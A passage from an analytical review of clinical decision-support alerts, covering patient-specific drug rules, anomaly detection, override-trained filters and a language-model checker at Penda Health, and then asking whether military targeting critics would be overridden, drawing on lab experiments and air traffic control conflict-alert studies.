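| Language model | Typed notes and the proposed plan | It generates a comment from patterns in its training text | It raises a problem that isn't there, or approves a bad plan |

### Rules that use test results and history

Some diuretics make the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. A simple check shows an alert whenever a patient on one of these drugs also gets a potassium supplement, even if a blood test has just shown that the patient needs it. A patient-specific rule can look up the doses and the latest potassium level before showing an alert.

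In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) wrote patient-specific rules for eight drug pairs. Clinicians at an Arizona hospital had overridden the alert for each pair more than 1,000 times in three months. Each rule is a decision tree with three possible results: avoid the combination; usually avoid it or reduce the risk; or take no special precautions. The rule for combining the antidepressant citalopram with another drug that lengthens the QT interval uses the dose, the patient's age and sex, the ECG, the potassium level and several diagnoses.

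The researchers then ran the rules on three months of the hospital's records for stays of at least 24 hours. Patients had received one of the eight pairs 3,020 times, and a simple check would have shown an alert each time. The rules classed 1,584 of these cases (52.4 percent) as needing no special precautions. The results for five of the pairs show how much the rules differed.

| Drug pair | Cases | Avoid | Usually avoid or reduce risk | No special precautions |
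|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citalopram with another QT-lengthening drug | 849 | 0 | 0 | 849 |
| Fluconazole (an antifungal) with an opioid | 282 | 0 | 0 | 282 |
| Fluconazole with an immunosuppressant | 350 | 313 | 0 | 37 |
| Warfarin with an antidepressant | 468 | 368 | 96 | 4 |
| Epinephrine with a beta-blocker | 176 | 0 | 176 | 0 |

For the first two pairs, the rules had the same effect as switching the alert off. That may be right, but it is surprising for 849 hospital cases, because the citalopram rule counts heart failure, sepsis and an age of 68 or over as risk factors. The researchers checked that the software followed the decision trees, but did not measure whether any patients came to harm. For warfarin with an antidepressant, the rule would have kept nearly every alert and, in most cases, shown the doctor a recommendation to avoid the combination.

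Rules can also need information that the record doesn't hold in a usable form. One branch of the epinephrine rule depends on whether a doctor is using the drug for dental work, dermatology or plastic surgery. The researchers could not program that branch because their database did not link a drug to the reason for giving it.

Chou and colleagues describe two hospital projects that used patient-specific alerts. In one, Muylle and colleagues limited interruptive alerts about potassium-raising drug pairs to patients with a recent potassium level of at least 5 millimoles per liter. Interruptive alerts fell by 92.8 percent, with no statistically significant change in how often patients developed high potassium. However, a rule like this produces no alert for patients without a recent test, whose risk is the most uncertain. A separate rule could prompt the doctor to order the test.

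In the other project, Daniels and colleagues made 30.2 percent of interaction alerts more specific to the patient and suppressed another 16.5 percent. The override rate fell from 93.9 to 46.8 percent. If the first two figures are percentages of the alerts shown, even removing all the changed alerts would have lowered the override rate only to about 89 percent, so clinicians must have accepted more of the remaining alerts. If they are percentages of the kinds of alert, changes to a few very common kinds could account for most of the fall.

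### Trials of tailored alerts

Randomized trials have had mixed results. In 2013, Duke, Li and Dexter published a six-month trial of alerts about drug interactions that raise potassium, with 1,029 outpatient physicians. The control group got the ordinary alerts, while the other group's alerts also showed the patient's latest potassium and creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. The researchers called patients high-risk if either result was already abnormal. The table shows the share of alerts that physicians followed.

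| | Alert with test results | Ordinary alert |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| Other patients | 14.6% | 18.6% |

The difference for high-risk patients could easily be due to chance. The difference for the others was statistically significant and may not be a bad thing, since normal test results are a good reason to go ahead with an order. But the physicians who were shown the results followed almost the same share of alerts for both groups of patients, so they either did not read the results or did not find them persuasive.

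Chou and colleagues point out that the software in this trial did not filter any alerts. It displayed the numbers and left physicians to interpret them. The trial therefore did not test a rule that hides the alert for low-risk patients and states the danger for the rest. Beeler and colleagues came closer to testing such a rule in a later randomized trial of patient-specific potassium alerts, but they also found a negligible effect. All their alerts were passive, so clinicians may not have seen the important ones.

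Alerts based on laboratory results reduced inappropriate prescribing in a trial that involved pharmacists. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts in pharmacy order entry, reports that the trial targeted drugs that patients should avoid or take at a different dose because of a laboratory result. The prescription was inappropriate in 49 percent of 3,796 cases under usual care and 33 percent of 3,639 cases with the alerts. This fits the earlier evidence that warnings work better when a pharmacist handles them.

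The largest success is the Dutch intensive-care trial, which gave some of the best evidence of benefit to patients. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) describe its design in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. The Dutch national interaction database came from outpatient care, and many of its warnings made little sense in a unit where staff monitor patients continuously. A panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists therefore identified the interactions that mattered there, which were those that doctors should always avoid or that needed more than the unit's standard monitoring. The panel rejected 38 percent of the 148 interactions it considered, and the software stopped showing alerts for those.

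Nine units switched to the tailored alerts one at a time, in random order, so units still waiting served as the comparison. The analysis covered 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. For every 1,000 drug doses given, patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations before the switch and 26.2 after. This 26 percent drop shrank to 12 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 18 percent) after adjustment for differences between units and patients. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that monitoring also improved when doctors could not avoid a combination, and that patients left intensive care sooner.

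The trial is good evidence for a short, well-chosen list of alerts, but weaker evidence that removing useless alerts makes doctors heed the others. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so for them the change added alerts. Every unit also got training and two reports comparing its risky drug combinations with those of the other units. The panel fitted the alerts to the type of ward, so two patients in the same unit on the same two drugs still triggered the same alert, whatever their test results.

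### Allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already taken

Allergy alerts may be the easiest to improve with patient data, because the record often shows that the patient has had the drug before. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of them. Only 9.7 percent of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related drug.

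In 70 percent of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. In 52 percent, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 percent of its allergy alerts because these patients presumably tolerate the drug.

The lower figure is much easier to defend, because the other 18 percent of alerts concern patients who got the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the recorded reaction. Even a later dose shows only that a nurse gave the drug, not that the patient was well afterwards. A cautious rule would require a dose after the allergy entry and no new reaction since, and would keep the alert if the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Nobody has yet tested such a rule at the hospital.

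Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8 percent when there was no record of that, so their responses would not have revealed which patients tolerated it. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that the prescribers in their study may override most interruptive alerts automatically.

### Flagging unusual orders

Experts have to write and maintain every patient-specific rule. Anomaly detection avoids this by learning from past records what clinicians usually do for similar patients, then flagging decisions that differ. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built an early system of this kind for patients recovering from heart surgery. For each possible action y, such as giving heparin, a model estimates how probable the action is for a patient in condition x. The anomaly score is

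Anom(x, y) = 1 − P(y | x)

If clinicians give heparin to 97 percent of similar patients, withholding it has a probability of 0.03 and an anomaly score of 0.97. The system calculates the score again with the next day's data and uses the lower of the two, so an action has to look unusual on both days to produce a strong alert. If new test results raise the probability of withholding heparin to 0.40, the second score is 0.60, and this becomes the alert score.

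This method can flag something the doctor has left out, which an interaction check cannot do. One patient had been taking a thyroid hormone before surgery, and the hospital order covered only a week. The patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order, so the system recommended renewing it.

The researchers trained the models on 2,878 patients from 2002 to 2004 and tested them on 1,608 patients from the next two years. Fifteen physicians then reviewed 222 of the resulting alerts, with three physicians judging each one. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so.

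| What the alert pointed out | Alerts | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| A missing laboratory test | 101 | 66% |
| A drug the patient was still getting | 66 | 49% |
| A missing drug | 55 | 40% |
| All | 222 | 55% |

The share of useful alerts rose from 25 percent for the weakest to 66 percent for the strongest, so a hospital could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. These figures are far better than those for most interaction alerts, but the researchers deliberately chose more of the high-scoring alerts for review. The physicians also often disagreed, with kappa scores between pairs of reviewers as low as 0.18. Because they reviewed only cases that the system had flagged, the study couldn't measure how many errors the system missed.

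Some false alarms occurred because relevant information was missing from the data the system used. The system recommended heparin for a patient whom surgeons had just taken back to the operating room for bleeding, because only the typed progress notes mentioned the bleeding. Another alert recommended stopping warfarin in a patient with a new mechanical heart valve. The patient's clotting test result was high, but not too high for someone with such a valve.

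The main problem is that a model of usual practice measures how common an order is, not whether it is correct, and better data would not solve this. If most doctors at a hospital give too high a dose to patients with poor kidney function, the right dose will look unusual. The method is therefore better at catching slips, such as a forgotten order or a drug chosen from the wrong line of a menu, than mistaken habits that a whole department shares.

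Later systems may do better. For the machine-learning system mentioned earlier, at two Boston medical centers, reviewers found almost 80 percent of sampled alerts valid. But results from one or two hospitals may not apply to others, because what counts as unusual depends on local practice. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) report in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that single-site studies dominate research on artificial intelligence in prescribing support.

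### Learning from overrides

An override model is trained on the alert log rather than on data about patients' treatment. It uses the details of an alert, such as the drugs, the patient and the prescriber, to estimate the probability that the clinician will override it. The hospital can then hide alerts that are very likely to be overridden. Clinicians also override some correct alerts, so this filter can hide those along with the mistaken ones.

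The kidney alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital show how a model trained on overrides could hide valid warnings. Staff there overrode all 37,100 dose-change alerts in one year, although about one in eight was valid. A model trained on that log would correctly predict an override for every one of those alerts. Using it to suppress alerts would lower the hospital's override rate but hide about 4,600 valid warnings a year.

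Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a more careful way to learn from overrides. They treat each override as an expert's preference, similar to the choices between two answers that developers use to train chatbots. Their system would sort overrides into five types, according to whether the clinician has information that the software lacks, disagrees with its judgment, lacks time, is following a local protocol, or lacks the skill to carry out the recommendation. Only some of these reasons mean that the recommendation was wrong.

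The last type leads to what they call suppression bias. Suppose 50 clinicians get a correct recommendation to start a heart failure drug. Thirty-five have little experience with it and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead, while 15 experienced clinicians accept. A system that counts everyone equally learns, by 35 votes to 15, to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians who are more skilled in that field. If an inexperienced clinician's vote counts 0.3 and an experienced one's counts 1, the vote is 15 to 10.5 in favor of the drug, and the system keeps recommending it.

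It is difficult to know which clinicians are skilled. The proposed system estimates this partly from how well a clinician's choices match its current model of good care, so clinicians who agree with the software gain influence over it. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and would reject a model whose preferred actions were associated with worse patient outcomes. They also warn that experienced clinicians may share a bias, which the weighting would amplify, and that the software cannot correct itself after it stops showing a recommendation, because nobody can then accept it. They suggest occasionally showing dropped recommendations again. The silent checks described for retired alerts would serve a similar purpose.

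None of the five types covers a clinician who never read the message. When physicians in Singapore dismissed catheter reminders in under a second, their clicks did not reflect a preference about the patient's care. Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, which developed the framework from its own software in use, and they have not yet published tests of the framework's predictions. They designed it for long-term illness, where a clinician sees the same patients for months and the software can record the outcome. They consider prescribing alerts a poor source of this kind of data, because the clinician responds once and the software usually records nothing more.

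A hospital could avoid many of these problems by training the filter on reviewers' judgments of the charts instead of on clicks. But chart review costs far more per alert, and disagreements among reviewers would limit the filter's accuracy.

### Language models that comment on the plan

Much of the information that would have prevented these false alarms is in typed notes. An interaction check may miss a remark that the patient gets a blood thinner from an outside clinic, and Hauskrecht's system could not use the note about the bleeding. A language model can process such notes together with the diagnosis and proposed treatment, and then comment on the plan. ATTENDING commented on anesthetists' plans in the 1980s, but it relied on a hand-built network of medical knowledge, which a language model does not need.

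Most tests of these models have used exam questions, invented patients or old records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) notes that fewer studies have tried them with real patient information or in realistic clinical settings. The main exception is AI Consult, a checker tested at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi.

Penda and OpenAI describe the checker in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda first built decision trees into its records software, but these could not handle the variety of problems its clinicians see. Its first language-model version commented only when a clinician asked. The later version checks the notes in the background and shows a color. Green means no action is needed, yellow offers advice, and red requires the clinician to review the comment before going on.

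A red comment therefore works much like a soft stop. The clinician may review it and still leave the plan unchanged, as doctors in Leuven usually did after a "very severe" alert. The share of visits that end with a red problem unresolved measures the checker's influence better than the number of red comments it shows.

Penda's early reviews of the tool were favorable, but Penda runs the clinics and OpenAI supplies the model, so both have an interest in its success. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, gives stronger evidence. It took place in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and included 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are clinicians but not doctors, to use the records software with the checker (52) or without it (51). Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within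 14 days.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions and notes. Patients did no better, at least in the short term. The medical news site ReachMD gives treatment failure rates of 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Spending on antibiotics was lower with the tool.

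The trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit or some harm. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 100 patients in each had a treatment failure. With so few failures, the true rate with the checker could be anywhere from about a fifth lower to nearly two fifths higher than without it. The range is wider still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in this setting. It quotes Bilal Mateen of the health organization PATH as saying that turning better decisions into measurable benefit is "much more challenging". A newer model might catch more errors, but the benefit would still be hard to detect because 98 percent of patients do well anyway.

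Averages over two weeks can also miss the cases where a checker matters most. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinician who credits AI Consult with catching a child's condition on a busy day. She said the child otherwise "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. One story can't show how often this happens, but a missed diagnosis like this might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

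Even if decisions improve on average, many of the red comments may be mistaken. A checker that showed red at every visit would catch every error, but clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Before a hospital uses a language model to check prescriptions, it could run the model silently and have pharmacists review a sample of the comments, recording both the false alarms and the share of known errors that the model caught. The sample should include green responses, because green marks the plan as fine, whereas an ordinary check shows nothing when it finds no problem. At UCSF, the nurse who doubted the 39 tablets gave them after the system confirmed the dose.

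## Whether a critic of targeting decisions would be ignored too

A targeting critic is software that checks a target a person has nominated and issues a warning if it finds a problem. The warning might be that the building is a hospital, that the identification is three weeks old, or that people have entered the area since the last check. Like most prescribing alerts, it would reach someone who has already made a decision.

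No published study appears to have measured how often people override a critic's objections in real targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the evidence on how militaries use AI of any kind as limited. The best available evidence comes from laboratory experiments and air traffic control, where people also get many false warnings.

### What the software would check

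The most detailed proposal is in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), from CNA, a US research organization that works for the military. The paper draws on about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half of them, the force attacked civilians it had mistaken for a military target. US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians were usually harmed because they were near a valid target.

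The table shows the four alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with, and adds an example of how each could be mistaken.

| Objection | How the software would detect the problem | How the objection could be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has entered the target area | It looks for new people around the target | The new arrivals are fighters |
| The scene has changed since the damage estimate | It compares the images used for the estimate with recent ones | The extra vehicle has nothing to do with civilians |
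| This is a different vehicle | It compares the vehicle with the one the crew was tracking earlier | The same vehicle looks different from a new angle |
| The site has a protected symbol | It recognizes signs such as a red cross or red crescent | The site has lost its protection, or fighters are misusing the symbol |

These alerts address known weaknesses in how people watch a target. Drone operators often zoom in just before an attack, so they can miss someone walking into the area. An infrared sight makes it harder to recognize a colored symbol. Militaries already have checks such as no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates, which forecast the harm to civilians. But an estimate describes a single moment, and Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard tool for checking whether the situation has changed since. The four alerts would cover only part of the problem. CNA's *Emerging Technologies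 and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm.

On August 29, 2021, a US drone struck a car in Kabul that the military believed belonged to a suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. Lewis and Ilachinski think an alert about people entering the area, perhaps combined with an automated pause, might have given decision-makers more time to look. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organization's premises that day. The military treated visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence of a threat, but it had no matching process for visits that suggested a driver was harmless. One case chosen in hindsight can't show how often the same checks would have flagged attacks on real bombers.

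Later proposals mostly aim to give people better information before they decide. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggests that large general-purpose models could fill gaps in analysts' thinking that might otherwise lead to civilian harm. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2025) cites CNA's idea of using AI to tell attack planners more about civilians' daily patterns. The AI session at a conference on the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan covered target identification, precision and strike delivery (Penn CERL, 2025). Lewis and Ilachinski themselves doubt that militaries will pursue their proposal, because they see no military choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

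### How many objections would be correct

The share of objections that are correct depends heavily on how often nominations are faulty. No military appears to have published that rate, so the table uses invented ones. The critic has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, like the prescribing check in the earlier example.

| Faulty nominations | Correct objections per 1,000 nominations | Mistaken objections per 1,000 nominations | PPV |
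|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| One in 100 | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

An operator would get at least 100 objections per 1,000 nominations in every row. Half of the objections would be correct at the highest fault rate, but only about one in 112 would be correct at the lowest.

The fault rate depends partly on when the critic runs. If it runs after analysts and lawyers have rejected most of the bad nominations, it has few left to find, and its positive predictive value (PPV) falls. Running it before their review would raise the PPV but miss later changes, such as a family coming home an hour before the attack.

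Adding checks makes high specificity harder to achieve. Four independent checks that each wrongly flag 2.6 percent of sound nominations would together flag about 10 percent of them. Each might look accurate when its developers test it alone.

Even at a PPV of 0.9 percent, the objections could be worth checking. If each takes five minutes to resolve, staff would spend a little over nine hours for every faulty nomination they found. That seems worth the time to avoid attacking a family by mistake, provided five minutes is enough to settle the question. But they would clear about 110 mistaken objections for each correct one, possibly under pressure to hurry.

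### Where targeting differs from prescribing

| Factor | Prescribing | Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty decisions | Low, so most alerts are false | Unknown, and probably lower after each review |
| Decisions per person | Many every day | Few in slow planning, many in a fast air campaign |
| Cost of delay | Usually small, but some patients need a drug urgently | Small for a fixed building, possibly lives for troops under fire |
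| Feedback on errors | The patient is often still in care, but harm is rare and hard to trace | Often late, disputed or absent |
| Blame | Suppliers fear leaving out a warning, and the log can count against the doctor | Probably similar, with added blame for letting a target escape |
| Reference data | Fairly stable drug rules, but outdated patient lists | Buildings change use, and people move within minutes |
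| Deception by an opponent | Rare | Likely |
| Power to block | Hard stops for a few orders | Undecided, though a pause is one option |

Whether a critic would be ignored could depend most on how many decisions each person has to make. Recent US targeting is often much faster than a commander weighing one grave decision at a time. Kahn and colleagues describe how a unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

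Suppose 20 people handle 1,000 nominations a day, and one in 1,000 is faulty. The critic in the earlier table would give each person about five objections a day, of which roughly one every three weeks would be correct. Clinicians in the New York study received about as many drug alerts a day and overrode nearly all of them.

Operators would also find it hard to learn which objections had been correct. After a strike, nobody may be able to visit the site, and the first account may be wrong. The US announced the Kabul strike as a success before news reports revealed who had died. A military can still learn from such incidents if it records them. Lewis and Ilachinski report that international forces in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, initially to answer outside allegations. Changes based on analysis of those records reduced the harm by 20 percent within a year. But analyzing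 many incidents months later gives an operator little help in judging today's objection.

Suppliers of a targeting critic would have much the same reason to include too many warnings as suppliers of prescribing software, since investigators would ask why the critic gave no warning before a strike on a hospital. Recording overrides might make operators more careful, or it might lead them to pick whichever reason is easiest to defend.

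A critic would also have to work with poor reference data. Lewis and Ilachinski give the example of a religious center that the military's records still list as a warehouse. A critic that relied on those records would fail to object when it should. If the records still listed a barracks as the school it used to be, the same critic would object to a valid target. If another program nominated the target from the same records, the critic could repeat that program's mistake.

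Prescribing software seldom has to deal with anyone trying to fool it, but opponents may try to fool a critic of targeting decisions. If fighters painted a red cross on an ammunition store, the critic would raise an objection that the operator should override. After several such cases, operators might distrust the symbol on a real hospital. Opponents could also try to trick the software into missing something it should flag. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists vulnerability to deliberate manipulation among the common weaknesses of decision-support AI.

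Giving the critic the power to pause an attack would make it harder to ignore. A pause does little harm if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, whereas a hard stop in prescribing can delay urgent treatment. Troops under fire would need an exemption, but operators could use it too freely. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, some air strikes in Afghanistan began in self-defense and continued after the danger had passed.

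### Experiments in which software objects to a target

In laboratory experiments, people have accepted objections too readily. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone exercises with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant judged from briefly shown images whether a place contained enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

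When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their first answers had been right 72.1 and 65.0 percent of the time, so only about 28 and 35 percent of the random objections would have been correct. Participants therefore accepted objections about twice as often as the objections were correct. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 percent.

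A real targeting cell would differ in ways that could reverse this result. The participants were not trained operators and could not check an image again. They made only 12 decisions and never learned whether the robot had been right, so they had little chance to tire of its objections or learn to distrust it. Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which does favor a critic that objects only to attacks.

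Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to the job, asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers after seeing it. They changed them a little more than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education.

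The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the description made almost no difference. This suggests that military users might pay more attention to a critic if they knew it had a good test record. The cadets' overall reluctance to change is harder to interpret, because they had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, and so had more reason to trust their first answers.

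### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

The closest field evidence comes from air traffic control. Controllers' software projects aircraft paths and shows a conflict alert if two aircraft are about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts at centers that handle aircraft between airports. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, with a range of 28 to 58 percent.

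Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored more of the true alerts or reacted more slowly. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), also found no link between the false alert rate and aircraft losing their required separation.

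The finding is encouraging, but it comes from only five facilities, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The alerts were also much more accurate than most drug interaction alerts. Their positive predictive value was 55 percent, whereas only 9 percent of the alerts for older Swedish patients warranted action.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had commissioned its own study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to respond properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts. At the centers that handle traffic between airports, controllers did not respond to 62 percent of them. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. The study may share data with Wickens's,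 since Wickens commented on the analysis and both covered five such centers.

When controllers responded to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. If these late alerts are added to the unanswered ones, about 87 percent of alerts gave controllers no useful information. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) instead puts the share of unnecessary alerts at 62 percent, the same as the share without a response. By either count, most alerts led to no new action, even though the controllers were keeping the aircraft apart. A high override rate for a targeting critic could be similarly misleading if operators had already dealt with the problem.

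In *ATC Signaling Systems* (2020), Ruskin, Corvin and Rice attribute the Wickens result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their task. Rice also worked on the Wickens study, so he is partly explaining his own finding. The explanation is plausible, but doctors are professionals too, and they still dismiss valid alerts.

The way controllers work suggests a more specific reason. *The Complexity of Signal Detection in Air Traffic Control Alert Situations* (Allendoerfer, Pai and Friedman-Berg, 2008) describes controllers and software monitoring the same traffic at the same time. A controller can therefore often judge an alert at a glance, while a doctor may have to open the patient's chart. The controller also sees within minutes whether the two aircraft pass safely. And a conflict alert is about the movement of aircraft, so it may not feel like criticism of a decision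 the controller has just made.

An operator watching live video could quickly check a targeting critic's warning that someone has entered the area. A warning that the identification is three weeks old would be more like a drug alert, because the operator would have to search the files or ask another analyst to check it. Operators might therefore heed the first kind of objection and routinely override the second, even though both come from the same software.

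Air traffic control warnings can be much less accurate. At a West African facility, experts judged 313 of the 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*. The PPV was therefore 0.6 percent, slightly below the worst case in the targeting example. People may also switch off a warning they distrust. Ruskin and colleagues note that controllers have done this, and that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had a gas alarm system inhibited for a year before the disaster so that false alarms would not wake them.

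### Would operators override it?

Operators would probably override a critic routinely if they were under pressure and its objections were usually wrong. An operator who has spent hours building the case for a target, and whose commander is waiting, has little reason to welcome another mistaken objection. Operators may also reject correct information. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The crew were not responding to a long series of false alarms, so better accuracy alone might not have saved the airliner.

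The argument that a critic would be heeded depends on there being few decisions and enough time to check them. A planning team that considers ten buildings a week might get one objection a week from the critic in the example. The team could send a drone for another look, losing an hour or two if the objection was mistaken. The possible deaths would justify the effort, and several people could discuss the objection before anyone overrode it. The team would then probably heed the critic even if most of its objections were wrong.

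The wording of an objection may also affect whether people ignore it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned the machine's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may be more likely to listen to a critic that points out two new people beside the house than to one that calls the attack unjustified.

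A critic seems likely to work in slow, deliberate planning. In a fast campaign, people would probably click past its objections routinely, unless those objections were rare and usually correct. Fast campaigns are the more worrying case, because the use of Maven in Iran suggests that militaries want AI partly to make targeting faster.

### What a trial should measure

A military could first run the critic silently, as a hospital might with a language model, while reviewers judge a random sample of nominations, including ones that triggered no objection. This would give a first estimate of the fault rate and of the critic's sensitivity and positive predictive value in real use. If reviewers found a fault before an attack, they would have to report it immediately, even though that would affect the results.

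The next stage would randomly assign teams to work with or without the critic. It should measure:

- how often operators recheck or withdraw a nomination after a correct objection, and how often they do so after a mistaken one
- how often they miss a fault when the critic is silent, compared with teams that have no critic
- how long each objection takes to resolve, and how many valid attacks it delays or prevents
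- whether responses to correct objections decline over several months or on the busiest days

Real nominations may contain too few faults for this comparison. If one in 1,000 is faulty, a critic that catches 90 percent of faulty nominations would have to review about 111,000 nominations to make 100 correct objections. Researchers could instead plant faults in exercises, much as hospitals enter dangerous orders for fictitious patients.

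But planting too many faults in an exercise would make the critic look better than it is. If one target nomination in ten were faulty, half of the critic's objections would be correct, and operators would have good reason to take them seriously. The same operators might stop reading them in a war where only one objection in 112 was correct. To test this, 200 operators could each handle 112 objections, one of them correct, which would give the trial 200 correct objections at a realistic PPV.

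One group in the trial could send every objection to a second analyst, who would filter them for the operator, as pharmacists have done for prescribers. Another team should play the opponent, displaying false protected symbols and trying to make the software miss real ones.

Before the trial, the military should decide which results would lead it to change or remove a check. It would also need to keep comparing the critic's objections with what investigators find after attacks. Lewis and Ilachinski report that militaries do not correct their damage-estimate models in this way, and an uncorrected critic could repeat the same mistakes for years.
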